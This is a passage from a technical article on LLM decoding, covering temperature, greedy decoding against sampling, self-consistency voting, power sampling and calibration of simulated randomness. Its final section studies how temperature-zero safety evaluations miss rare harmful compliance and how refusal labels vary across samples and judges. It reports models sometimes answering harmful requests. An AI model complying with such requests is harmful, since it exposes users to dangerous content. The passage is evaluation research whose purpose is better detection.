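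The Llama results give some evidence that preference training adds to the narrowing. Tulu-SFT, which was trained only on examples, was usually the post-trained version closest to the base model. But this comparison covers only one family of models, and text-davinci-002 shows that training on examples can also produce a very narrow distribution.

Preference training could have this effect without anyone intending it. Suppose the base model gives equal probability to each of the eleven numbers from 0 to 10, and raters find 7 slightly more convincing than the others. With the same reward gap and penalty as in the earlier example, where a split of 52 to 48 became 89 to 11, training would raise the probability of 7 from 9% to 42%. The reward is calculated for each answer separately, so varying the answers does not increase it.

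*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes a general version of this problem called typicality bias, in which human raters systematically prefer familiar text to unusual text. *PRISM* (2026) similarly attributes lost variety to post-training data and learned weights as well as decoding.

### Describing a coin and flipping it

A model that can tell whether flips came from a given coin may still simulate that coin badly. Xiao, Zenn and colleagues (2025), in *Flipping Against All Odds*, showed Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct sets of 100 flips from a computer program and asked whether each set came from a coin with a given bias. The model was usually right. The researchers then had it produce 100 flips of its own for each coin, in separate calls, and asked it the same question about those. Except for coins that always land on one side, it failed much more often to match the flips to the coin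 it was meant to simulate.

These results are consistent with each other. A model asked for the chance of heads can put nearly all its probability on "one half", which is the right answer. When a model is asked to flip a coin, only the frequencies of heads and tails over many calls can be right or wrong. The two requests also lead to separate next-token distributions, and training can make one accurate without affecting the other.

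Xiao and colleagues measured the bias on 101 coins whose chance of producing a 1 instead of a 0 ranged from 0% to 100%. They made 100 calls for each coin, leaving the temperature and other settings at their defaults. Across four prompt wordings, Llama's frequency of 1s was off by an average of about 20 percentage points. When the prompt mentioned only the chance of a 1, the average error was 25 points, and Llama produced too many 1s. When the prompt stated both chances, starting with the chance of a 1, the average error fell to 12 points.

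Longer reasoning before the answer helped Llama slightly but did not consistently help GPT-4.1-nano or Qwen-2.5. Coronado-Blázquez also tested a small version of DeepSeek-R1, whose reasoning sometimes included dozens of candidate numbers, imaginary dice and the digits of pi. Its output was still far more predictable than a random number generator's, and the number it returned often differed from the one it had reached in its reasoning.

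### Verbalized rejection sampling

To reduce the bias, Xiao and colleagues adapted rejection sampling, a classical method that draws samples from an easy distribution and discards some of them. They call their version verbalized rejection sampling because the language model decides, in words, which samples to keep.

Suppose the goal is a coin that lands heads 30% of the time. An ordinary program first flips a fair coin. The prompt gives the language model the result, the fair coin's probabilities and the target probabilities, and asks whether to accept or reject the flip. In general, with target P and proposal Q, the model should accept result x with probability

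A(x) = P(x) / (M · Q(x))

where M is the largest value of P(x)/Q(x). Here M is 0.7/0.5 = 1.4, so the model should accept every tail and about 43% of heads. Heads then make up 0.43/1.43, or 30%, of the accepted flips.

For Llama, this cut the average error from about 20 percentage points to 6. Even a perfect random number generator would have an average error of about 3 points in this test, because 100 flips rarely match the target exactly. The method also reduced the bias of the other three models tested.

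This works even though accepting 43% of heads is itself a biased coin flip, because errors in that decision partly cancel out. If the model accepts 53% of heads instead of 43%, heads make up about 35% of the accepted flips instead of 30%, so a 10-point error shrinks to about 5 points. A model that made the same 10-point error when flipping the coin directly would produce 40% heads.

The wording of the prompt also helps, for reasons that remain unclear. When the researchers always proposed a 1, so that the program supplied no randomness, Llama's average error was still only about 12 points. Llama often left M out of the formula in its written reasoning. Telling it to include M raised the error in this version to 18 points, but raised the full method's error only from 6 to 7. Xiao and colleagues conclude that most of the benefit comes from the algorithm. The results with that instruction fit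 this conclusion, but without it, the prompt alone accounts for more than half of the improvement.

A well-calibrated result from this method is little evidence of how well the model flips coins on its own. For a fair coin, the correct rule is to accept every flip, so all the randomness comes from the outside program. The method also depends on the model's decoding settings. With greedy decoding, the model would either accept every head or reject every head, as long as its computation was exactly reproducible. If it also accepted every tail, a coin meant to land heads 30% of the time would land heads either 50% of the time or never.

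### Asking for the whole distribution

In verbalized sampling, which Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2025, the model writes several possible answers with a probability for each. In an example from *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI*, a user asks for five jokes about coffee and their probabilities, and a program then picks one joke at random, weighted by those probabilities. The chosen joke can differ from one call to the next even at temperature zero, because the program makes the random choice after the model has finished writing.

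Much of the extra variety may come from just asking for a list. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) compared verbalized sampling with a plain request for all the answers, using simple questions that have many answers. The researchers scored how fully up to 100 responses covered the possible answers. With GPT-4o, the plain request scored 92.8%, compared with 77.6% for the original verbalized sampling prompt and 87.2% for a rewritten version. With an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the plain request scored 92.4%, above the original prompt's 89.3% but slightly below the rewritten prompt's 93.8%.

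When a model lists several answers with a probability for each, the list can show that the model is able to produce answers it almost never gives when asked for only one. But the written probabilities are not the model's token probabilities. A model can write "0.35" next to a joke that it would tell 99% of the time, or never, if asked for a single joke.

Huang, Diggans and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions*, found a gap of this kind in a pilot test about air travel. They asked Llama-3.3-70B to name one destination for a traveller leaving Indianapolis, and repeated the question 300 times. At a temperature of 0.2, it named Chicago's O'Hare airport every time. At temperature one, it named O'Hare 97% of the time and Chicago's other airport, Midway, 3%. When they asked it to write out probabilities instead, its answers covered 35 airports at 0.2 and 34 at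 temperature one.

Huang and colleagues interpret the written probabilities as the model's beliefs and the single choice as its best guess, but their data don't establish that. The 97 to 3 split comes from sampling at temperature one, so it estimates the learned distribution for the request to name one destination. The longer list was a response to a different request, and they had no record of real travellers' choices to compare it with.

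In the main experiments, models wrote out probabilities for 300 US airports, usually at a temperature of 0.2. The most probable destinations settled after a few repetitions of the same prompt, while the less probable ones kept changing. Different models also gave very different distributions. The 70-billion and 405-billion-parameter Llama models agreed on the most probable destination for only 30% of the 20 traveller profiles.

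To check whether sampling had produced these patterns, the researchers repeated the experiments with greedy decoding.

| Measure | Temperature 0.2 | Temperature 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Destinations in 20 answers, 70B Llama | 32 | 27 |
| Destinations in 20 answers, 8B Llama | 100 | 100 |
| Average destinations per traveller profile | 17.8 | 17.6 |
| Difference between summer and winter (0 = none) | 0.311 | 0.354 |

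The main patterns held. Repeated greedy answers still varied a little, which Huang and colleagues attribute to rounding in the hardware. Agreement between greedy decoding and a temperature of 0.2 is a fairly weak test because the two settings are so close. But the researchers also tried ten temperatures from 0.1 to 1.0, and the average share of probability written next to the top five airports fell only from 57% to 49% over that range.

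Greedy decoding made little difference here because each answer contained a whole distribution, written as a list of airport codes and numbers. Choosing the most likely token at each step doesn't remove the less likely destinations from that list. If the researchers had asked the 70-billion-parameter model for one destination from Indianapolis at temperature zero, it would almost certainly have answered O'Hare every time.

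## Maths and coding problems that fail at temperature zero and succeed when sampled

Unlike a model asked to name one airport, a model solving a maths problem writes many steps before its answer, and different steps can lead to the same answer. The probability of an answer is therefore the total probability of all the solutions that end in it. Greedy decoding generates a single solution and doesn't compute that total, so it can return an answer that the model would rarely give when sampled.

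Researchers have found many problems that models fail at temperature zero but can solve when sampled. They have also found that one random sample usually scores worse than the greedy answer. Sampling can reach solutions that greedy decoding misses, but it also adds mistakes.

### One likely solution against eight less likely ones

Suppose a model has nine ways to solve a problem, each starting with a different token. One has a probability of 0.2 and ends in a wrong answer. The other eight have a probability of 0.1 each and all end in the right answer. The right answer has a total probability of 0.8, but greedy decoding always gives the wrong one because it picks the most likely first token, which has a probability of 0.2.

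This depends on where the solutions diverge. A token's probability includes every solution that continues from it, so if the eight correct solutions began with the same word, that word would have a probability of 0.8 and greedy decoding would choose it. It fails here only because the correct solutions begin differently.

The table shows how often the model gives the right answer at each temperature. In the last column, the probabilities are closer, at 0.12 for the wrong solution and 0.11 for each correct one.

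| Temperature | Wrong 0.2, correct 0.1 each | Wrong 0.12, correct 0.11 each |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 88% |
| 0.5 | 67% | 87% |
| 0.2 | 20% | 84% |
| 0.1 | 0.8% | 77% |
| 0 | 0% | 0% |

In both cases the failure at temperature zero is a decoding artefact, since the model's samples are usually right.

### Letting the samples vote

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, proposed a way to estimate which answer has the highest total probability. Their method, self-consistency, samples many solutions, ignores the reasoning and returns the most common final answer. In the example with probabilities of 0.2 and 0.1, a majority of five samples would be right 94% of the time.

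They tested it on models that wrote out their reasoning after seeing a few worked examples. The table gives the percentage of problems solved on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths word problems.

| Model | Greedy decoding | Most common of 40 samples |
|---|---|---|
| UL2-20B | 4.1 | 7.3 |
| LaMDA-137B | 17.1 | 27.7 |
| PaLM-540B | 56.5 | 74.4 |
| GPT-3 (code-davinci-001) | 14.6 | 23.4 |
| GPT-3 (code-davinci-002) | 60.1 | 78.0 |

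One problem is to find the distance between two stops on a 60-mile bike trip, the first after 20 miles and the second 15 miles before the end. PaLM's greedy solution subtracted 20 from 60 and answered 40. Two sampled solutions reached the correct answer, 25. One subtracted both distances from 60, and the other worked out that the second stop was at mile 45.

The improvement came from voting, since single samples did no better than greedy decoding. On AQuA, a set of algebra questions, UL2-20B scored 23.6% with greedy decoding, 19.7% on average with one sample and 25.3% with a vote among ten samples. Searching for a more probable solution, using beam search with ten candidates, lowered the score to 16.1%.

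Voting also helped less when LaMDA wrote only equations. Its score rose from 5.0% to 6.5%, a much smaller gain than when it wrote full sentences. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the equations being short, which gives the model fewer chances to vary its solutions.

The researchers also tried weighting each vote by the probability of the whole solution. PaLM's score on GSM8K fell from 74.4% to 59.9%, close to the greedy score, likely because more probable solutions already appear more often among the samples, and weighting them again lets a few solutions decide the result. When the researchers corrected the weights for length, the weights became nearly equal and the score rose to 74.1%.

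A vote can only find the answer the model gives most often. If the right answer has a probability of 40% and a single wrong answer has 60%, taking more samples makes the vote more likely to pick the wrong one. The result also depends on the sampling settings, which here included temperatures of 0.5 or 0.7 and, for most of the models, truncation to the 40 most likely tokens.

### Success from near zero to high temperatures

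Orly, Shem-Ur and Oz (2026), in *One Temperature to Rule Them All?*, measured how success on individual problems changes with temperature. They tested GPT-OSS 20B, Mistral 7B Instruct and two sizes of Qwen3 (0.6B and 8B) on problems from three benchmarks:

- LiveCodeBench, which consists of programming problems.
- MATH-500, a set of 500 competition maths problems.
- Hi-ToM, which asks multiple-choice questions about what characters in a story believe about one another's beliefs.

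For each problem, they typically drew 1,500 samples at each of 16 to 38 temperatures, from as low as 0.075 to as high as 4.2.

On nearly every problem, the model either succeeded at temperature zero and did worse as the temperature rose, or failed at zero, improved up to some positive temperature and then declined. If the computation is exactly reproducible, the model gives the same answer every time at temperature zero, so its success rate there must be 0% or 100%. If the success rate also has a single peak across temperatures, only these two patterns are possible.

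The researchers didn't run greedy decoding, so the success rate at temperature zero is inferred. Their curve-fitting method also allows only one peak, so the fitted curves can't reveal problems with several peaks. They say the measurements themselves show no sign of such problems.

Some of the problems that fail at temperature zero are easy, with success rates that are already high at the lowest nonzero temperatures and peak very close to zero. Orly and colleagues call this pattern common and suggest that such problems need only a little randomness to move the model off its wrong greedy solution. In the closer case in the earlier table, for example, the right answer appears 77% of the time at a temperature of 0.1 and never at zero. An evaluator who ran only greedy decoding would conclude that the model can't solve such a problem.

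On harder problems, one attempt may be a poor measure of what the model can produce. The next table shows the percentage of LiveCodeBench problems that each model solved in one attempt and in at least one of 512 attempts.

| Model | One attempt, T = 0.1 | One attempt, T = 1 | 512 attempts, T = 0.1 | 512 attempts, T = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 20B | 34.4 | 40.2 | 81.4 | 96.7 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | 17.8 | 14.3 | 37.3 | 89.1 |
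| Qwen3-8B | 58.5 | 57.3 | 75.4 | 95.5 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 1.1 | 3.6 | 31.2 | 77.9 |

These percentages leave out problems that a model solved less than once in 1,000 attempts at its best temperature, so they are higher than ordinary benchmark scores. For Qwen3-0.6B, only 85 problems remained.

With one attempt per problem, Mistral did better at temperature 0.1, but with 512 attempts it did far better at temperature 1. At the low temperature, it mostly repeated the same failures. But a solution that appears once in 512 attempts is hardly a typical answer for the model. A majority vote would never select it, and a user would need a test program to recognise it. When greedy decoding fails on such a problem, its output fairly represents what the model usually does. The failure is a decoding artefact only if correct answers are common in samples at temperature 1.

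Guessing can also inflate success at high temperatures. With one attempt per question on Hi-ToM, the best temperatures were between 1.05 and 2.5. Each question has 15 options, so random choice is right about 7% of the time. The researchers kept only questions that a model had answered correctly less than 30% of the time at its best temperature. If a model gives a wrong option most of the probability, making its choice more random will raise its score even if it has learned nothing about the right one.

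Wu, Mirhoseini and Tambe (2025), in *On the Role of Temperature Sampling in Test-Time Scaling*, generated one greedy solution per question and 1,024 samples at each of twelve temperatures from 0.1 to 1.2. To guard against lucky answers, they had GPT-5 compare the reasoning on some AIME problems with solutions written by people. They recommended spreading attempts over several temperatures, because different problems need different ones. Orly and colleagues confirmed that this can help, but found that a single temperature chosen to suit the number of attempts usually does nearly as well.

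### Why greedy decoding often beats a single sample

*The Good, The Bad, and The Greedy* (Song, Wang and colleagues, 2025), first released in 2024, provides the best-known evidence for greedy decoding. The study compared greedy decoding with untruncated sampling at temperature one on GPT-4-Turbo and six open assistant models with 6 to 34 billion parameters. They averaged the scores of 16 to 128 samples per question, depending on the test.

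| Test | Models for which greedy decoding scored higher | Greedy score minus average sampled score |
|---|---|---|
| HumanEval (short programs) | 7 of 7 | 5.5 to 26.7 |
| GSM8K (maths word problems) | 7 of 7 | 0.7 to 11.5 |
| Arena-Hard (difficult technical requests) | 6 of 7 | −0.1 to 7.6 |
| MMLU-Redux (multiple-choice questions) | 6 of 7 | −2.9 to 2.7 |
| MixEval (mostly short answers) | 5 of 7 | −0.2 to 2.1 |
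| AlpacaEval 2 (general requests) | 1 of 7 | −2.4 to 2.4 |

Llama-3-8B-Instruct had the largest gap, scoring 58.5% on HumanEval with greedy decoding and 31.8% with sampling. It was also the exception on MMLU-Redux, scoring 50.7% with sampling and 47.8% with greedy decoding. AlpacaEval was the only test on which sampling generally did better, perhaps because its requests are simpler and more open-ended, but most of the differences were small. On GSM8K, sampling lowered the scores of two smaller Qwen2 models even more than that of the 7-billion-parameter version. The 1.5-billion-parameter model fell from 63.1% to 36.5%, and the 0.5-billion-parameter model from 31.7% to 14.3%.

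Song and colleagues say they don't know the reason. One plausible explanation is that a single bad draw can derail a long answer, as described earlier. With a 0.2% chance of a fatal mistake at each token, 18% of 100-token programs will contain at least one. Greedy decoding avoids these mistakes as long as the right token is the most likely one. Of the settings in common use, untruncated sampling at temperature one is the most exposed to them.

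These averages don't conflict with the results of voting. Suppose a model has a 0.6 probability of answering each problem correctly. Single samples will average 60%, but greedy decoding might get every problem right, and a majority vote over many samples would. In the example with nine solutions, single samples score 80% and greedy decoding scores zero. Song and colleagues' results suggest that problems where greedy decoding beats single samples outweighed problems where it does worse in their tests, but both kinds can occur in the same benchmark.

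Llama-3-8B-Instruct solved 67.6% of the GSM8K problems with greedy decoding (temperature zero), but when it was sampled 128 times per problem, at least one sample was correct for 98.3% of them. So for at least 30.7% of the problems, greedy decoding failed but some sample was correct. Some of those successes must be luck, but automatic graders that chose among the samples without seeing the right answers still reached about 85%.

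Greedy decoding can also reach the right answer by luck. In a problem from Song and colleagues, a boy pays $60 for ten karate classes and wants to know how many he can miss before the cost exceeds $10 per class. Qwen2-7B's greedy solution gave the correct answer, 4, while 89% of its 128 samples were wrong. But the greedy solution calculated that each class cost $6 and subtracted that price from the number of classes. The correct method divides $60 by $10 to find that he must attend six classes, and subtracts those six from ten. The example is therefore poor evidence that greedy decoding produces better reasoning.

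### Mixed results with newer models

More recent comparisons don't consistently favour either greedy decoding or sampling. *EVALOOOP* (2025) measured how many rounds of writing a program, describing it and rewriting it from the description thirteen models could complete. They averaged 6.38 rounds with greedy decoding and 6.37 with sampling. Temperature also made little difference, up to a value of one, to the two stronger Gemini 3 models that Gao and colleagues tested. At a temperature of 2.0, however, Gemini 3 Pro lost about 10 percentage points with text prompts and 18 with images.

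In *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026), sampling at temperature 0.6 lowered the score of Llama 3.1 8B, an ordinary assistant model, from 66.7% to 60.0% on competition maths. It raised the score of a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 from 95.0% to 97.2% on a logic test, but the gain was not much larger than the variation in that model's sampled scores. Because the two models were given different tests, we can't conclude from these results that reasoning training caused the difference.

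Sampling gave a clearer benefit in *Extreme Low-Bit Inference in Reasoning Models* (2026), which compressed reasoning models to two bits per weight. Qwen3-32B's accuracy rose from 60.6% with greedy decoding to 65.0% with sampling at temperature 0.6, partly because it looped less. The smaller Qwen3-8B stayed at 16% to 17% with either method, because compression had damaged it so badly that almost every response looped or reached the length limit.

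The effect of temperature also depends on how the model was trained. *One-shot Entropy Minimization* (2025) reports that models trained with reinforcement learning often scored better on maths as the temperature rose, while models trained only to be more confident in their predictions scored worse. The paper's explanation is that reinforcement learning can make useful tokens more probable without making them the most likely choice. If so, reinforcement learning does more than strengthen the base model's existing preferences, and output at temperature zero may not show all of the improvement.

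### Favouring whole solutions instead of tokens

Self-consistency adds up solutions that share an answer. Another approach, power sampling, aims at the power distribution described earlier, which favours individual solutions that are probable as a whole:

π(x) ∝ p(x)^α, with α > 1

where p(x) is the model's probability for a complete solution x. At α = 4, a solution that was twice as probable as another becomes 16 times as probable.

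Suppose a model has a 0.4 probability of starting a solution by setting up an equation and a 0.6 probability of starting by guessing a number. The equation leads to one solution, which is correct. A guess leads to one of two equally likely solutions with different wrong answers, so each has an overall probability of 0.3. Greedy decoding starts with a guess. At a temperature of 0.25, sampling starts with the equation only 16% of the time, because 0.4⁴ is much smaller than 0.6⁴. Power sampling at α = 4 raises the probability of each whole solution to the fourth power, so the equation's weight is 0.4⁴ and the guesses' combined weight is 0.3⁴ + 0.3⁴. It therefore starts with the equation 61% of the time.

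Karan and Du argue that power sampling is useful for reasoning, where a probable token can commit the model to continuations that are each improbable. But power sampling doesn't always favour the right answer, as the earlier example shows.

| Method | Right answer: one wrong solution, eight correct | Right answer: equation or guess |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 0% | 0% |
| Sampling at T = 0.25 | 33% | 16% |
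| Power sampling, α = 4 | 33% | 61% |
| Sampling at T = 1 | 80% | 40% |
| Most common of very many samples | about 100% | about 100% |

When eight correct solutions each have a probability of 0.1, power sampling does as badly as a low temperature, because the wrong solution is more probable than any one of them. Power sampling helps when the model gives correct solutions higher probabilities than wrong ones. Zenn and Geiping's results, described earlier, give reason to doubt that models do this, since more probable answers to the same question were generally no more likely to be correct, except in competition mathematics.

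Karan and Du approximate the power distribution with the Metropolis-Hastings algorithm, which compares only two solutions at a time and so never needs the total over all of them. It starts with one solution x, picks a random position, keeps the text before it and has the model rewrite the rest. The new solution x′ replaces the old one with probability

A = min{1, [p(x′)^α · q(x | x′)] / [p(x)^α · q(x′ | x)]}

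Here q(x′ | x) is the probability of proposing x′ when the current solution is x. Including q corrects for the model proposing some solutions more often than others. The unknown total over all solutions would appear in both the numerator and the denominator, so it cancels.

Suppose the algorithm in the equation example rewrites from the first step at a temperature of 0.25. It proposes the equation only 16% of the time, but it always accepts a move from a guess to the equation and accepts the reverse move only one time in eight. After many steps, it has the equation 61% of the time, which is the equation's probability under the power distribution.

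For real models, Karan and Du built solutions in blocks of 192 tokens and made ten such rewriting attempts after each block, with α = 4 and proposals sampled at a temperature of 0.25. On MATH-500, this took almost nine times as many tokens as ordinary sampling. They compared the results with reinforcement learning on maths problems.

| Model and test | Ordinary sampling | Low temperature | Power sampling | Reinforcement learning |
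|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, MATH-500 | 49.6% | 69.0% | 74.8% | 78.5% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, HumanEval | 32.9% | 51.2% | 57.3% | 53.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, MATH-500 | 49.8% | 62.8% | 70.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, HumanEval | 32.9% | 52.4% | 62.2% | 56.1% |
| Phi-3.5-mini-instruct, MATH-500 | 40.0% | 47.8% | 50.8% | 40.6% |
| Phi-3.5-mini-instruct, HumanEval | 21.3% | 58.5% | 73.2% | 13.4% |

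Power sampling beat low-temperature sampling in every row, and also on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, where it led by 1.5 to 7.1 percentage points. But much of the improvement over ordinary sampling came from the lower temperature alone. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500, the lower temperature accounted for 19.4 points of the 25.2-point gain. This agrees with Song and colleagues' finding that sampling at temperature one lowers accuracy.

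The comparison with reinforcement learning is uneven because the training used only maths problems, while HumanEval tests coding. Phi's HumanEval score fell from 21.3% to 13.4% after training, so the trained model is a weak baseline there. On maths, where the training should help most, reinforcement learning stayed 3 to 4 points ahead for the two Qwen models.

Increasing the sharpening beyond α = 2 changed accuracy on MATH-500 little, and accuracy was highest at α = 4. Karan and Du note that maximising probability isn't necessarily best for reasoning. Power sampling kept more variety than reinforcement learning. Given several attempts at each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B solved more problems with power sampling than after reinforcement learning. With many attempts, power sampling matched ordinary sampling from the base model.

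It is unclear how closely these outputs follow the power distribution, since Talwar and colleagues found that such methods don't reach it with realistic amounts of computation. In *Sample Where You Struggle*, Guo, Guo and colleagues (2026) trace part of the problem to rewriting from random positions. The power distribution differs from the model's own mainly at a few clusters of uncertain tokens, so they concentrate the rewriting there. The method in *Explore Broadly, Reason Sharply* (2026) runs a second, less sharpened search alongside the main one and sometimes swaps solutions between them. This lets the main search jump to a probable solution it would be unlikely to reach through small changes.

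### When the greedy answer is a fair guide

Greedy output is most likely to match a model's best answer when the answer is short or the model is nearly certain at each step. In Song and colleagues' tests, greedy decoding and sampling usually differed by less than 3 points on multiple-choice and short-answer questions. On long problems, checking whether sampled solutions agree is helpful. Wang and colleagues found that accuracy correlated strongly with the share of samples that agreed with the majority answer, and that five or ten samples gave most of the benefit of majority voting.

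If the greedy answer is also the most common sampled answer, it is a reasonable guide to which answer is most probable under the model. If most samples agree on a different answer, greedy decoding has probably followed a solution that is unlikely overall. When the samples are widely scattered, no answer is clearly the most probable, and the greedy answer may be right or wrong by chance.

Sampled programs rarely match word for word, so evaluators run tests on several samples instead of taking a vote. A single greedy failure is weak evidence that a model can't write a working program. Greedy success can also overstate how often users will get one. Llama-3-8B-Instruct scored 58.5% on HumanEval with greedy decoding, but at temperature one it produced a working program about 32% of the time.

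## Refusals of harmful requests, and rare behaviour that one answer misses

A single refusal at temperature zero is weak evidence that a model won't answer a harmful request. Assistants learn to refuse such requests in post-training, and evaluators often check this by sending each request once at temperature zero. If the model gives a harmful answer in 1% of samples, this check will usually record a refusal. The refusal isn't a decoding artefact, since 99% of samples also refuse. But a service that samples thousands of answers to the request will produce harmful ones that the test missed.

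In the studies that measured both the average rate of harmful answers and which requests sometimes got one, the average changed fairly little with temperature. Low temperatures mainly made it harder to tell which requests would sometimes get a harmful answer.

### How many answers it takes to see a rare one

If a response has probability q and the samples are independent, the chance of seeing it at least once in k samples is

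1 − (1 − q)^k

For q = 1% and k = 100, this is 63%. A 95% chance takes 299 samples.

By the same formula, a model can have a small probability of giving an unwanted response even if no sample contains one. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Unlearning and Alignment for Large Language Models* (Scholten, Günnemann and Schwinn, 2024) proposed reporting an upper bound on that probability instead of the observed rate alone. When none of n samples contains the response, the 95% bound is 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or about 3/n for large n.

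| Samples | Chance of seeing a 1% response | 95% upper bound if it never appears |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 95% |
| 3 | 3% | 63% |
| 20 | 18% | 14% |
| 100 | 63% | 3% |
| 299 | 95% | 1% |

The bound in the first row holds for one random sample, not for a greedy answer. If a model's refusals share an opening and its harmful answers begin in many different ways, greedy decoding can refuse every time even when most samples comply, as in the maths example with eight correct solutions.

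The number of samples needed also depends on the temperature. If the choice between refusing and complying comes down to one token, with probabilities of 99% and 1%, the temperature formula gives these results:

| Temperature | Chance of complying | Samples for a 95% chance of seeing it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 299 |
| 0.7 | 0.14% | about 2,100 |
| 0.5 | 0.01% | about 29,000 |
| 0 | 0 | never |

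Nucleus sampling with p = 0.95 would remove the 1% token. Evaluators therefore need to use the users' settings to estimate what users will see, and to sample at temperature one without truncation to find out what the model has learned.

### Requests that get a refusal one time and an answer the next

*The Instability of Safety* (Larsen, 2026) measured how often refusals change. Larsen sent 876 harmful requests from two public test sets to four assistant models with 7 to 12 billion parameters. Each model answered every request 20 times, with five random seeds at each of four temperatures. Another model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, labelled each answer as a refusal, a partial answer or full compliance. The table gives the percentage of requests whose answers did not all get the same label.

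| Model | T = 0 | T = 0.3 | T = 0.7 | T = 1 | All 20 answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 4.9 | 9.9 | 11.3 | 12.6 | 18.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5.1 | 12.7 | 17.2 | 23.6 | 27.3 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 9.2 | 15.4 | 20.1 | 22.8 | 26.3 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 12.0 | 17.6 | 18.6 | 18.4 | 27.7 |

Many of these changes were between a refusal and a partial answer. Across the four models, an average of 24.9% of requests changed label, but only 11.4% did when Larsen counted partial answers as refusals. The changes were also concentrated in certain subjects. In a separate analysis of Llama, 89.3% of 112 copyright-related requests were unstable, meaning that fewer than 16 of the 20 answers had the same label, while none of the 15 requests about self-harm were unstable. Larsen sorted the requests by keyword, so the categories are rough.

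Full compliance was lowest at temperature one, at 3.0%, even though refusals were less stable there. Larsen suggests that answers at that temperature may be less coherent and so fail to engage with the request, which would not make the model meaningfully safer. Still, the result contradicts the simple idea that raising the temperature makes a model comply more.

The seed controls the random draws, so it should make no difference at temperature zero. Label changes at that setting must come from rounding in the hardware or from the judge. Llama's five greedy answers were identical, character for character, for 73.4% of requests, compared with 17.6% for Qwen 2.5. The judge gave mixed labels to identical answers in 1 of the 643 such requests for Llama and 9 of the 154 for Qwen 2.5. It therefore caused at least 9 of Qwen 2.5's 81 label changes at temperature zero, and would account for about 51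 if it was equally inconsistent on the other requests.

A second judge, Llama 3.1 70B, agreed with Claude on 89.1% of the answers from the two models whose answers both judges labelled. When Larsen kept only the answers on which the judges agreed, the share of requests that changed label fell from 26.8% to 17.5%. He warns against treating the difference as judge error, because discarding disputed answers also discards real borderline cases.

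Judge error matters more as the behaviour gets rarer. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, give the expected measured rate as

measured rate = TPR · q + FPR · (1 − q)

where q is the true rate, TPR the share of harmful answers that the judge catches, and FPR the share of harmless answers that it wrongly flags. With a true rate of 1%, a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 2%, the measured rate is 2.9%, and about two-thirds of the flagged answers are harmless. Such a judge would also have an 87% chance of flagging at least one of 100 answers from a model that never misbehaves. Repeated sampling finds a judge's rare mistakes as well as a model's, so someone needs to read the flagged answers.

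### What 98.7% agreement measures

Larsen also reports that a single answer from Llama agrees with "multi-sample ground truth" 98.7% of the time at temperature zero and 90.3% of the time at temperature one. He concludes that one answer per request is enough at temperature zero.

The ground truth at each temperature, however, is the most common label among the five answers at that temperature. The 98.7% therefore comes from comparing one greedy answer with the majority of five greedy answers, including itself, so it measures repeatability. With exactly reproducible computation and a consistent judge, the figure would be 100% for any model, even one that always refuses at temperature zero and usually complies at temperature one.

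Comparing the labels of greedy answers with those of answers at temperature one would show whether greedy answers are representative. Larsen collected both but doesn't report that comparison. He does report that a single answer drawn from all 20 agrees with the majority of the 20 in 92.5% of cases, but this figure combines all four temperatures, and a quarter of the answers are greedy.

Agreement with the majority of sampled answers is also the wrong measure for rare harm. If a model complies with a harmful request 20% of the time, its majority label is "refusal", and an evaluator who recorded only that label would miss the risk.

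### Harm per answer and harm per request

"Failure rate" can mean either the share of answers that are harmful or the share of requests that get at least one harmful answer in k attempts. The second share cannot fall as k grows. Comparing a single greedy answer with the worst of many samples changes both the temperature and the number of attempts.

Chouldechova and colleagues gave two Llama 2 chat models 100 harmful requests under 49 decoding settings, which varied in temperature and kind of truncation, and drew 49 answers to each request under each setting. The share of harmful answers stayed around 20% except at the highest temperatures, but the share of requests with at least one harmful answer among the 49 rose with temperature and with looser truncation.

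The average did not show a change in how harmful answers were distributed across requests. As the temperature rose, many requests became less likely to get a harmful answer, while others went from almost no chance to a small one. Suppose a model always gives a harmful answer to one of five requests and never to the other four. The average rate is 20%, and 20% of requests get a harmful answer no matter how many times each is asked. If a higher temperature changes the probabilities to 60% for the first request and 10% for each of the others, the average is still 20%. But each of the other four requests now has a 99.4% chance of getting at least one harmful answer in 49 attempts.

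*Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (Broadwater, 2026) found that temperature had a small effect on the share of answers that failed. Broadwater first tested one small model, Gemma 3N E4B, with 100 answers per prompt at each temperature. The failure rate, which included harmful answers and failures to refuse, was 5.5% at temperature zero, 6.8% at 0.7 and 7.6% at one. The rate at temperature zero was therefore nearly three-quarters of the rate at one. Broadwater treats the failures at temperature zero as a sign of random behaviour, but an average of 5.5% could also come from a model that fails every time on about one prompt in 18 and never on the rest.

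He tested that model and three others, including GPT-4o, on about 225 prompts. With three answers per prompt at temperature zero, the average failure rate was 14.4%, and 81.7% of model-prompt pairs had no failures. He then drew 100 answers per prompt at temperature zero, 50 at 0.5 and 20 at 0.8. He reports that estimated failure rates rose with the number of answers and settled after about 20 to 50, and that models with similar scores in the three-answer test differed by up to a factor of two.

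The reported rise is puzzling, because taking more samples makes an estimate of the failure rate per answer more precise but shouldn't raise it on average. More samples do raise the share of prompts with at least one failure. Broadwater gives few numbers for these results, so it is hard to check which quantity grew. He also sampled each prompt five times as often at temperature zero as at 0.8. A failure with a 1% probability per answer would appear in 63% of sets of 100 answers but only 18% of sets of 20.

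With enough prompts, three answers per prompt can therefore give a fair estimate of a model's average failure rate, but they can't identify the prompts on which it fails once in a hundred attempts.

### Do temperature-zero tests hide most of the risk?

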